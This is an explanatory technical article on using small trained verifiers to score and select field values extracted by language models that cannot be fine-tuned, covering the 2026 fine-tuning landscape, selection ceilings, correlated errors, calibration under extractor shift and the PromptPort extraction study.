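# Small trained verifiers for the outputs of language models that cannot be fine-tuned

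## What it means to verify a model's output instead of fine-tuning the model

Information extraction is the task of turning free text into named fields, such as the date and total on an invoice or the drug and dose in a doctor's note. Many companies now use a large language model for this task through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and get text back. The model will get some of the fields wrong. The standard remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task so that its weights change. Customers who use the model through an API often can't do this, but they can train a second, far smaller model, called a verifier, that reads the text together with the large model's answer and estimates whether the answer is correct.

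### A caption and its six fields

In *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) tested a verifier on short texts about photographs, such as "Shot with Canon EOS R5 at f/2.8, ISO 400". The large model (the extractor) must fill six fields: camera, lens, ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), aperture, shutter speed and focal length. It returns them as JSON, a common text format for named values, with "null" for any value the caption doesn't give. The correct output for this caption has Canon EOS R5 as the camera, 400 as the ISO, f/2.8 as the aperture and null for the other three fields.

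An extractor can make mistakes even on a task this small. It might shorten the camera to "Canon R5", which is right or wrong depending on how strictly one matches names. It might also fill in a lens that the caption doesn't mention. Canon sells a 24–70mm f/2.8 zoom that fits this camera, so the guess would be plausible and well formed. A format check would miss this error, so the value has to be compared with the caption. Each proposed value, from one model or one sample of a model, is a candidate, and the verifier scores candidates.

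### What each level of access permits

*BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of adapting a language model by what the user can access. White-box access gives the user the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access gives the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but not the weights. Black-box access gives only the text the model returns.

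Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. The procedure runs a labelled example through the model, measures how far the prediction is from the label, and works backwards through the network to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error. It adjusts the weights slightly in those directions and repeats. Google Cloud describes its own service in these terms and recommends it for behaviour that is hard to specify in a prompt, such as a particular output format. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains only a small set of parameters, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* presents it as less costly than full fine-tuning, with a lower ceiling on quality. But LoRA still requires the backward pass through the original model, as Sun and colleagues point out, so someone who sees only the model's text output cannot use it.

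A user who can see a large model's token probabilities can steer its output without changing its weights. In a method called proxy-tuning, the user fine-tunes a small open model, records how the tuning shifted that model's token scores, and adds the same shifts to the large model's scores as it generates text. This works only if the API returns the scores, and according to Sun and colleagues, the leading commercial models of 2024 did not return them in usable form. A user who gets only text can rewrite the prompt or process the answer after it arrives, as a verifier does.

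### Fine-tuning as a service, late 2026

A provider can fine-tune a model for customers who have no access to its weights. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes one such service. The customer uploads a file of labelled examples (Google advises at least 100 to 500), sets a few options such as the number of passes over the data, and gets an address for calling the tuned copy. The weights never leave Google. Sun and colleagues complain that customers of such services cannot see what the provider trained, must hand over their training data, and pay much more than for ordinary use. Having to hand over the data may be enough to rule out these services for a hospital.

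The larger difficulty now is finding a provider that offers fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it shut out those that had not called a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft sells its own fine-tuning of OpenAI models on a separate timetable, but companies had only until 31 March 2026 to become fine-tuning customers for the models listed in Microsoft (2026), including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

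Anthropic's API does not offer fine-tuning, though Anthropic's *Glossary* invites interested customers to ask their contact at the company. Customers could previously tune Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model of that generation, through Bedrock, the hosted-model service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS (*Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). AWS accepts no new tuning jobs on models in its "Legacy" state, which Claude 3 Haiku entered on 10 March 2026 in the one region where customers could tune it (AWS, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*). Meta's Llama models have since stopped accepting new tuning jobs too. Of the text models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, only Amazon's own Nova family can still be tuned. Bedrock also sells reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a scoring function replaces the labelled answers, for Nova 2 Lite and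 two open-weight models (AWS, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*).

Google is the exception because it expanded its fine-tuning offer during 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. All four are Flash or Flash Lite models. The notes list no tuning for Gemini 4, the newer generation, through 23 November. Tuning is also available only on Google's cloud platform. The company's simpler developer API has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*.

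Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can still fine-tune them, and cloud companies offer fine-tuning as a service on rented hardware. Amazon SageMaker AI, for example, supports Google's Gemma 4, Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models*, 2026). A company starting out in December 2026 can therefore tune a Gemini Flash model, a Nova model or an open-weight model, but not a Claude model through Anthropic's standard API or an OpenAI model through OpenAI's self-serve platform. If one of the models it cannot tune is the best extractor for its documents, the company has to either use a different model or use that one without fine-tuning.

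### The verifier and its training data

A verifier is a function v(x, y). It takes an input x (the caption) and a candidate y (a value for a named field, such as "lens: 24–70mm f/2.8") and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y is correct for x. Kotte trained a verifier with 66 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It takes the caption and the whole JSON answer and returns six of these estimates, one for each field. An LLM judge does the same job with a large model that is prompted, but not trained, to grade answers.

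The training data are triples of input, output and label, where the label c is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. To collect them, a company runs its extractor over captions whose correct values it already knows and compares the extracted values with the correct ones, field by field. A thousand captions with six fields each, run through four extractors, give 24,000 triples. The comparison needs a rule for what counts as a match, and the verifier learns that rule from the labels. If the rule counts "Canon R5" as wrong, the verifier learns to give it a lower score.

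Triples can also come from everyday work. A clerk who ticks "wrong" beside a field produces a usable triple, whereas a fine-tuning example would also need the right value. But a good extractor produces few mistakes to learn from. At 97 percent accuracy, a thousand checked values contain about thirty wrong ones.

Training then adjusts the verifier's own weights to reduce a quantity called binary cross-entropy. For a single triple it is

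L = −[c · log v + (1 − c) · log(1 − v)]

with natural logarithms. If the verifier gives 0.9 to a correct value, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 0.9 to a wrong one, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. The procedure averages the loss over all triples and follows the gradient downwards, exactly as in fine-tuning, except that the gradient runs through the small model only. The extractor never changes, and nobody needs access to its insides.

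Minimizing this loss trains the verifier to estimate the probability that a candidate is correct, so its score can be used for more than ranking. Suppose that a fraction p of the candidates that look alike to the verifier are correct, and that it gives them all the score v. Their average loss is −p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v). The derivative with respect to v, −p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v), is zero only when v = p, so the loss is lowest when the score equals the true frequency. This argument assumes enough data and a network flexible enough to fit them, and it does not cover captions unlike those in training.

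Sun and colleagues also train a small model g(x, y) to steer a large one, but its scores only compare answers to the same caption. They train g to rank good answers above the large model's own, and they weight each answer by the large model's probability times exp(g). Adding the same constant to g for every answer to one caption does not change the ranking, so g can pick the best of several answers without indicating whether that answer is any good.

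### Choosing, withholding and referring

A company can use the score in three ways. It can run several extractors, or one extractor several times, and keep the value with the highest score. If one model returns the invented zoom lens and another returns null, a verifier that scores null higher corrects the error. The company can also leave the field blank when the score falls below a threshold, or send the field to a person, who looks at the caption and types in the right value.

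Choosing among candidates is the only method that can replace a wrong value with a correct one without a person. It works only if at least one candidate is correct. The probability of this is the candidate coverage, and no verifier can raise the system's accuracy above it. The best possible result is oracle selection, which means using the correct answers to pick the best candidate. Withholding removes errors but also some correct values. Referral corrects errors but takes somebody's time.

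Kotte chooses among candidate values for a field and writes null when none scores high enough. Null is also the correct value for a field that the caption does not mention. If the model invents a lens and Kotte replaces it with null, the output is correct by coincidence, but a reader cannot tell whether the caption names no lens or the system was unsure. A separate mark for withheld fields avoids this confusion.

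### How to score a verifier

The table lists ten values that an extractor might return for the Canon caption and two other captions, sorted by the verifier's score. The values and scores are invented, and each field's true value appears in its caption. Ten values are far too few to measure a real system but enough to show the arithmetic.

| Field | Extractor's value | True value | Score | Correct? |
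|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Canon EOS R5 | Canon EOS R5 | 0.97 | yes |
| ISO | 400 | 400 | 0.95 | yes |
| Aperture | f/2.8 | f/2.8 | 0.93 | yes |
| Focal length | 50mm | 50mm | 0.90 | yes |
| Camera | Nikon Z6 | Nikon Z6 II | 0.85 | no |
| Shutter speed | 1/500s | 1/500s | 0.80 | yes |
| Aperture | f/4 | f/4 | 0.70 | yes |
| ISO | 500 | 800 | 0.45 | no |
| Lens | 85mm GM | 85mm GM | 0.40 | yes |
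| Shutter speed | 1/2000s | 1/200s | 0.15 | no |

Seven of the ten values are correct before any verification, so the base rate is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the system accepts seven values without review, so the accepted share is also 0.7. (Many papers call this share "coverage", which is easy to confuse with candidate coverage.) One of the three wrong values, the truncated Nikon, is accepted, so the false acceptance rate is one in three.

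F1 measures the quality of the whole output. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, recall is the share of true values that the system returned correctly, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). With no verifier, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.7. If the system blanks the three lowest-scoring fields, precision rises to 0.86, recall falls to 0.60 and F1 is 0.71. The share of errors among the returned values falls from 30 to 14 percent, but F1 barely changes. Raising the threshold to 0.88 leaves four values, all correct, but lowers F1 to 0.57.

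The other two uses score better on F1. If a second extractor had read the ISO as 800 and the verifier preferred that value, eight of ten fields would be correct and F1 would be 0.80. A careful person who checked the three rejected fields would bring F1 to 0.90. F1 is therefore a fair way to evaluate a verifier that chooses between values, but a poor way to evaluate one that withholds them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5 on average. Seven correct and three wrong values form 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong value. The correct value scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

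AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.81, but a threshold of 0.6 then rejects everything. Halving also makes the scores poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities no longer match the observed frequencies. The usual measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we group the values into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With two bins split at 0.5, the original scores have an ECE of 0.01 and the halved ones 0.345. Picking the best of several candidates requires only the order of the scores, but a company that wants to promise its customers a given error rate needs calibrated scores.

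The share of accepted values that are wrong also depends on the base rate, which is how often the extractor is right. At the 0.6 threshold, this verifier accepts six-sevenths of the correct values and a third of the wrong ones. If those two rates held for other extractors, about 2 percent of the accepted values would be wrong with an extractor that is right 95 percent of the time, and about 37 percent with one that is right 40 percent of the time. A verifier's accuracy means little without the base rate, because a verifier that accepted every value from the better extractor would be right 95 percent of the time.

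## Theory: the limits of choosing among candidates and the conditions for transfer

The success of a system that picks among candidates is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

Fine-tuning can raise the first factor, candidate coverage, by changing the values that the extractor proposes, but a verifier that only selects among the proposed values cannot.

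A company can also raise candidate coverage by sampling the extractor more often or adding a second one. How much of the extra coverage reaches the output depends on the verifier's mistakes.

### What extra candidates are worth

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, t the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = tp, and the total probability that a candidate is accepted is s = a + f(1 − p). The system draws N candidates, picks at random among those the verifier accepts, and leaves the field blank if there are none, which counts as a failure.

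Picking at random among the accepted candidates is the same as shuffling all N and taking the first one the verifier accepts. For the kth candidate to be the system's answer and correct, the verifier must reject the k − 1 before it, and the kth must be correct and accepted. The probability of that is (1 − s)^(k−1) · a. Adding up over k gives a geometric series:

success = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

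The term in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted values that are correct. It does not depend on N, so it is an upper limit on what more candidates can achieve.

If an extractor is right 60 percent of the time and a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct values and 10 percent of wrong ones, then a = 0.57, s = 0.61 and the ceiling is 0.934. If the verifier instead accepts 30 percent of wrong values, the ceiling is 0.826.

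| Candidates | Candidate coverage | Success, f = 0.10 | Success, f = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.792 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.879 | 0.801 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.926 | 0.824 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.826 |

With one candidate, the system does slightly worse than the extractor alone, because the verifier rejects one in twenty correct values and there is no other candidate to use instead. Iyengar found a larger loss of this kind on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When a verifier filtered single attempts by a coding agent, the share of bugs fixed fell from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. For the extraction system, most of the gain comes from the second and third candidates, and candidates after the fifth add almost nothing.

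The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds. Dividing the probability of an accepted correct value by that of an accepted wrong one gives

odds at the ceiling = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

In the example, the odds are 9.5 × 1.5, or about 14 correct values for each wrong one. Halving the false acceptance rate would double these odds, whereas raising t from 0.95 to 1 would raise the ceiling only from 0.934 to 0.938. Fine-tuning changes p, the extractor's accuracy. If it raised p to 0.8 and left t and f unchanged, the ceiling would rise to 0.974, so fine-tuning improves both the candidate coverage and the best result that selection can reach.

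Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the same limit by analysing the verifier. In the notation used here, they show that the gain over the extractor alone is p(1 − p)(t − f)/s when the number of draws is unlimited. If the verifier accepts wrong values as readily as correct ones, the gain is zero for any number of candidates.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such ceilings in programming. Their models wrote solutions to the short exercises in two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and the benchmarks' own unit tests served as the verifier. A larger hidden set of tests then showed which of the passing solutions were correct. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number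 of attempts could bring them level with it. A company that pairs a cheap extractor with a verifier can face the same limit. With the verifier in the example, an extractor that is right 60 percent of the time can never match one that is right 95 percent of the time.

### Fields that every model gets wrong

So far every field has been equally hard. Suppose instead that one field in ten defeats every extractor, perhaps because a scan is illegible or a label misleading, and that p stays at 0.6 on the rest. No candidate for the impossible fields is ever correct, so the ceiling falls from 0.934 to 0.9 × 0.934 = 0.841. (If the other fields were easier, so that the extractor's average accuracy stayed at 0.6, the ceiling would be 0.855.)

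On the impossible fields, each new candidate gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong value. With f = 0.10, the probability that it accepts at least one of N candidates is 1 − 0.9^N.

| Candidates | Correct, all fields | Wrong, all fields | Blank, all fields | Wrong value accepted on an impossible field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.046 | 0.441 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.083 | 0.126 | 0.271 |
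| 5 | 0.833 | 0.099 | 0.067 | 0.410 |
| 20 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.012 | 0.878 |

Going from five candidates to twenty adds 0.8 points of correct values and 4.7 points of wrong ones. Nearly all the fields still blank after five candidates were impossible and should have stayed blank.

Stroebl and colleagues saw the same thing in their programming data and built a simple model of it. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they class 58 percent of tasks as easy, with 87 percent of attempts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13 percent correct. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that 16 percent of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are wrong. If the tests reject the first attempt, the task is hard with probability 0.83, and 42 percent of the solutions accepted on the second attempt are wrong. After a second rejection, the figure rises to 58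 percent.

The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted four points for a wrong solution and added one for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. An invoice system with a similar balance of harm and benefit would do better to send a field to a person after two or three rejections than to run the extractor again.

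The growth in the last column of the table assumes that each wrong candidate differs from the others. A small verifier's score is a fixed function of the caption and the value, so the same wrong value gets the same score every time. If every extractor misreads the field in the same way, the chance of a false acceptance stays at 0.10 however many times the company asks. Real extractors probably fall between these two cases. Iyengar lists duplicated answers among the things the formula leaves out.

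### Taking the highest score

Kotte's system takes the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. This rule uses the whole range of scores, so describing it takes more than one pair of values for t and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve provides these pairs by plotting t against f as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that for a single query the rule's accuracy depends only on p, the ROC curve and the number of candidates.

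For two candidates the result is short:

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUROC

The selected answer is correct if both candidates are correct, or if only one is and the verifier ranks it first, which happens with a probability equal to the AUROC. If each candidate is correct with probability p = 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.81, choosing between two candidates gives an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for a perfect verifier.

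With many candidates, only the far left of the curve matters, where the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts almost nothing. The formula for the ceiling's odds is the same as before, with the slope of the curve at its origin in place of t/f. A slope of 5 means that a correct value is five times as likely as a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. At p = 0.6, that gives odds of 7.5 and a ceiling of 0.88. If some correct values outscore every wrong one, the ceiling is 1.

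Two verifiers with the same AUROC can therefore produce very different accuracies as the number of candidates grows. Dorner and colleagues had a small Qwen model answer a school maths problem and compared several verifiers on its answers. Accuracy was nearly identical with up to three candidates and then diverged. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the curve, any results with few candidates are compatible with a limit anywhere from zero to perfect accuracy. So a trial with three candidates per field is a poor guide to accuracy with thirty.

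The AUROC in these formulas compares candidates for the same field, but companies usually compute it over all their fields at once. The pooled AUROC tends to be too high because a verifier can get a good one just by scoring easy fields above hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two values for one field. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 pooled across tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

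Since every candidate requires an API call, a company may prefer to draw them one at a time and stop at the first that passes a threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, stopping early is at least as accurate as taking the best of N with the same average number of draws, though the advantage disappears as the number of draws grows. In the running example, this method takes an average of 1/s = 1.64 calls per field and reaches the ceiling of 0.934. But on an impossible field it takes ten calls on average and always ends with a wrong value, so the number of calls needs a limit.

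### Errors that models share

A second extractor adds coverage only where the first one fails. Suppose that two extractors are each right with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between one being right and the other being right. The probability that at least one is right exceeds p by

p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

At p = 0.6, the second extractor adds 24 points of coverage if the two fail independently, 12 if ρ = 0.5, and about 5 if ρ = 0.8.

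Measured correlations between models' failures are high. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies. If their failures were independent, mixing the two models should have gained 5 points, but it gained only 1.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. These results suggest that combining the best extractors on the market would help less than it would if their failures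 were independent, though neither study looked at extraction.

Researchers disagree on whether it helps to avoid models from the same family. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The errors of different models correlated at about 0.65 on robust measures, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest.

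Shared errors are especially harmful to majority voting, the usual way to combine models without training anything. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. A trained verifier can in principle choose a minority answer, so it could close some of the gap between 90.5 and 98.4 percent. But with 15 models and a short list of options, some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses.

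*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that adding correlated models can stop reducing the error. The second-best extractor may therefore be the wrong one to add to the best. According to Iyengar, when the verifier is perfect, moving some of the attempts to a second model helps only if that model does better on the tasks where the first still fails after all its attempts. To check this, a company needs both extractors' answers on a labelled sample, not just the average accuracy of each.

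Verifiers share errors too. Iyengar examined eight LLM judges on 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The ratio t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so on the pooled figures the extra calls lowered the ceiling. The same procedure helped on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Calling a small trained verifier twice has no effect, because it returns the same score.

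### The argument for transfer

Suppose a company has trained its verifier on the outputs of four extractors and now wants to switch to a fifth. One reason to keep the verifier is that whether y is correct for x does not depend on which model wrote y, as long as the company keeps the same rule for what counts as a match. The aperture in the Canon caption is f/2.8 whichever extractor proposes it. It also matters that the verifier takes only the text and the value as input, because the same token probabilities could mean different things for different extractors.

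A new extractor therefore changes how often each candidate appears but not its label. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of a classifier's inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A verifier that had learned the true probability of correctness for every pair of text and value would not need retraining for any new extractor.

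Training brings a real verifier's scores close to the truth only for the kinds of candidate it saw often. *Shift Happens* (2021) makes a similar point about classifiers in general, that covariate shift can make a classifier perform worse unless it is already optimal. So the argument also requires that the training data covered the kinds of error the new extractor makes.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a number on this premise. They study reward models, the scorers that developers use to train language models, but the mathematics carries over:

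average error on the new model ≤ C × √(mean squared error in training)

Here the average error is the gap between the average score and the average true value. The coverage coefficient C (unrelated to candidate coverage) measures how far the new mix of candidates differs from the training mix. C² is the sum of w²/u over all kinds of candidate, where u is a kind's share in the training mix and w is its share in the new one.

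Suppose that 1 percent of the training candidates are invented lenses, and that the verifier gives all of them a score of 1 but makes no errors on the other candidates. Its mean squared error in training is only 0.01. If 20 percent of the new extractor's candidates are invented lenses, C is 2.16 and the bound is 0.216. The actual average error is 0.20, so the bound is nearly tight. If the training data had contained no invented lenses, the training error would have been zero, but C would be infinite and the bound would put no limit on the error with the new extractor.

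The same arithmetic is a reason to train on several extractors. If the verifier's data came in equal parts from four extractors, and a fifth makes the same kinds of error in any blend of the four, C cannot exceed 2. Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change of model and another for the change of prompts. Both factors may apply when a company switches extractors and document types in the same week.

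*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about verifiers for step-by-step reasoning. The number of labelled examples needed to learn a good verifier grows only with the logarithm of the number of verifiers to choose from, but the verifier is guaranteed to be accurate only on the distribution that supplied the examples. The guarantee no longer holds if a model keeps revising rejected answers until one passes, because the verifier gets many chances to err and the revised answers may be unlike any in training.

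Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger kind, the "trustable" verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty answer, regardless of its source. Such a verifier would transfer to any extractor. It would also make the extractor nearly unnecessary, because a caption contains a limited number of words and phrases, and a verifier that accepted only the correct one could find it by checking them all. A small model that cannot extract well alone is unlikely to be trustable, and its usefulness depends on the extractors proposing a few good candidates, with mistakes similar to those in its training data.

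### What a score of 0.90 means for a different model

Even when the new extractor makes familiar errors, the verifier's scores can be wrong as probabilities. For example, if 600 of 1,000 training candidates are correct, the base rate is 0.6. If the verifier cannot distinguish 15 percent of the correct candidates from 2.5 percent of the wrong ones, that group contains 90 correct and 10 wrong candidates, and a well-calibrated verifier scores them all 0.90.

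If a better extractor produces 1,000 candidates, 900 of them correct, and the same percentages hold, then 135 correct values and 2.5 wrong ones receive the score of 0.90. The probability that a value with this score is correct should therefore be 0.98. For a weaker extractor with 300 correct values out of 1,000, 45 correct values and 17.5 wrong ones receive the score, so the probability should be 0.72.

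This is consistent with the premise that correctness does not depend on the model, because the premise concerns a particular value for a particular text, whereas a score of 0.90 is an average over many pairs that the verifier cannot tell apart. A better extractor puts fewer wrong values into that group. If the verifier could separate correct pairs from wrong ones perfectly, it would give only scores of 0 and 1, and those scores would need no correction.

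In general, the odds of being correct equal the odds at the base rate times the strength of the evidence. Here a score of 0.90 means odds of 9, and the base rate of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5, so the evidence is worth a factor of 6. To adjust for a new extractor, the company keeps the 6 and replaces the 1.5:

| Base rate | Odds at the base rate | Times 6 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.90 |
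| 0.9 | 9 | 54 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 2.57 | 0.72 |

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment for medical classifiers. The derivation assumes label shift, which here means that the new extractor's correct values have the same distribution of scores as the old extractor's correct values, and likewise for wrong values. This assumption fails if the new extractor's mistakes are harder to spot, and there is some evidence that stronger models do make more convincing errors. If 10 percent of the better extractor's wrong values scored 0.90, instead of 2.5 percent, a value with that score would have a 0.93 probability of being correct.

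The correction keeps one extractor's scores in the same order, so it affects thresholds but not the choice among that extractor's candidates. To accept only values with at least a 95 percent chance of being correct, a company needs a raw threshold of 0.76 for the extractor with base rate 0.9 and 0.985 for the one with base rate 0.3. The correction can also reverse a choice between extractors. A raw score of 0.85 from the stronger extractor corrects to 0.97, while a raw score of 0.90 from the weaker one corrects to only 0.72.

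All this requires the new base rate p, which a company does not know on the first day. The company can estimate p without labels from the share of values the verifier accepts, s. Since s = tp + f(1 − p), p = (s − f)/(t − f). If the verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10 accepts 86.5 percent of the new extractor's values, the estimate is 0.9. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a more refined method that uses the scores directly, and notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

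Estimates of this kind rely on the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the new extractor is right only 70 percent of the time, but its errors are convincing enough for the verifier to accept half of them. The accepted share is then 81.5 percent, and the formula gives a base rate of 84 percent instead of the true 70. Checking 200 of the extractor's values by hand would estimate the true rate to within about six percentage points and show which wrong values the verifier had accepted.

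## A controlled experiment on extraction: the PromptPort study

The camera captions in the running example come from the PromptPort study, the most direct test so far of a trained verifier on extraction. Kotte, who works at Adobe, built PromptPort for developers who access their models through an API. The system sends a caption to several models, repairs the format of their answers, scores every field with a small verifier and assembles one record. On the test captions, it reached an F1 of 0.890, compared with 0.685 for the best single model. It is much less clear how much of that gain a company using one commercial model would get.

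### Captions, models and broken JSON

The data set has 248,964 captions for training, 37,344 for tuning and 37,346 for testing. The captions contain the typos and abbreviations common in real text. Six small open-weight models did the extraction: Gemma-9B, Gemma-2B, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3 and StableLM. Kotte used only the text they returned, so they stood in for closed models. Each model ran with both a zero-shot prompt, which contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt, which adds three worked examples.

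The study gives each model two F1 scores. One uses strict parsing, which counts an answer only if it is valid JSON with exactly the six expected keys and values of the right type. Many answers that contained the right values failed this test. Depending on the model, 35 to 45 percent of the failures were valid JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the rows of backticks that mark text as code. Another 20 to 30 percent had the JSON in the middle of conversational text, and 10 to 20 percent had commentary after it. The remaining failures had missing keys, extra keys or broken syntax.

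The second score is calculated after fixed rules clean up the output, with no training and no further model calls. The rules strip the code fences, find the most plausible stretch of JSON, repair trailing commas and single quotes, ignore capitalization in key names, standardize how units are written so that "f2.8" matches "f/2.8", and set missing keys to null.

| Model (zero-shot) | Strict parsing | After clean-up | Gain |
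|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.421 | 0.588 | 0.167 |
| StableLM | 0.168 | 0.312 | 0.144 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.522 | 0.656 | 0.134 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.116 | 0.246 | 0.130 |
| Phi-3 | 0.284 | 0.398 | 0.114 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.685 | 0.745 | 0.060 |

Formatting accounts for only about an eighth of the gap between the best and worst model, which is 0.569 under strict parsing and 0.499 after clean-up. With the few-shot prompt, clean-up widens the gap from 0.415 to 0.460. The table therefore doesn't really support Kotte's opening claim that unreliable formatting, rather than poor understanding, causes failures in production. Most of the difference between these models comes from the weaker ones getting the values wrong, which is a problem for the verifier.

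### Keep, override or abstain

The verifier is a 66-million-parameter classifier built on DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT language model. It scores all six fields of an answer at once. Training took about two hours on a single GPU. If Kotte used all six models' answers to every training caption, the verifier learned from about 1.5 million caption-answer pairs, each with six labels.

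PromptPort starts from the answer of the strongest single model, the base model, and applies three rules to each field. It keeps the base model's value if the verifier scores it above a first threshold. It replaces that value with another model's if the other value scores above a second threshold and substantially higher than the base value. If no candidate reaches the first threshold, it abstains and writes null. Kotte chose the thresholds on the tuning captions to maximise F1 while maintaining precision.

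The rules might work as follows for the caption "Shot with Canon EOS R5 at f/2.8, ISO 400". The values, scores and thresholds are all invented. The thresholds are 0.60 to keep, 0.80 to override, and a lead of at least 0.20 over the base value.

| Field | Base model's value | Score | Best other value | Score | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Canon R5 | 0.35 | Canon EOS R5 | 0.96 | override | Canon EOS R5 |
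| ISO | 400 | 0.97 | 4000 | 0.05 | keep | 400 |
| Aperture | f/2.8 | 0.95 | null | 0.06 | keep | f/2.8 |
| Lens | 24–70mm f/2.8 | 0.12 | null | 0.91 | override | null |
| Shutter speed | 1/250s | 0.20 | 1/125s | 0.25 | abstain | null |
| Focal length | null | 0.90 | 50mm | 0.08 | keep | null |

All six outputs are correct, including the nulls for the lens and the shutter speed. One model proposed null for the lens, and the verifier selected it. Every model invented a shutter speed, and the verifier rejected them all, leaving a null that is correct only by coincidence.

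The rules as Kotte states them do not cover one case. If the base value scores 0.40 and the best alternative scores 0.70, the base value scores too low to keep, and the alternative scores too low to replace it but too high for the system to abstain. Anyone who rebuilds PromptPort will have to decide how to handle this case.

### Close to the oracle

| Stage | Zero-shot F1 | Few-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
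| Best single model, strict parsing | 0.685 | 0.599 |
| Best single model, after clean-up | 0.745 | 0.678 |
| Six models with the verifier | 0.890 | 0.842 |
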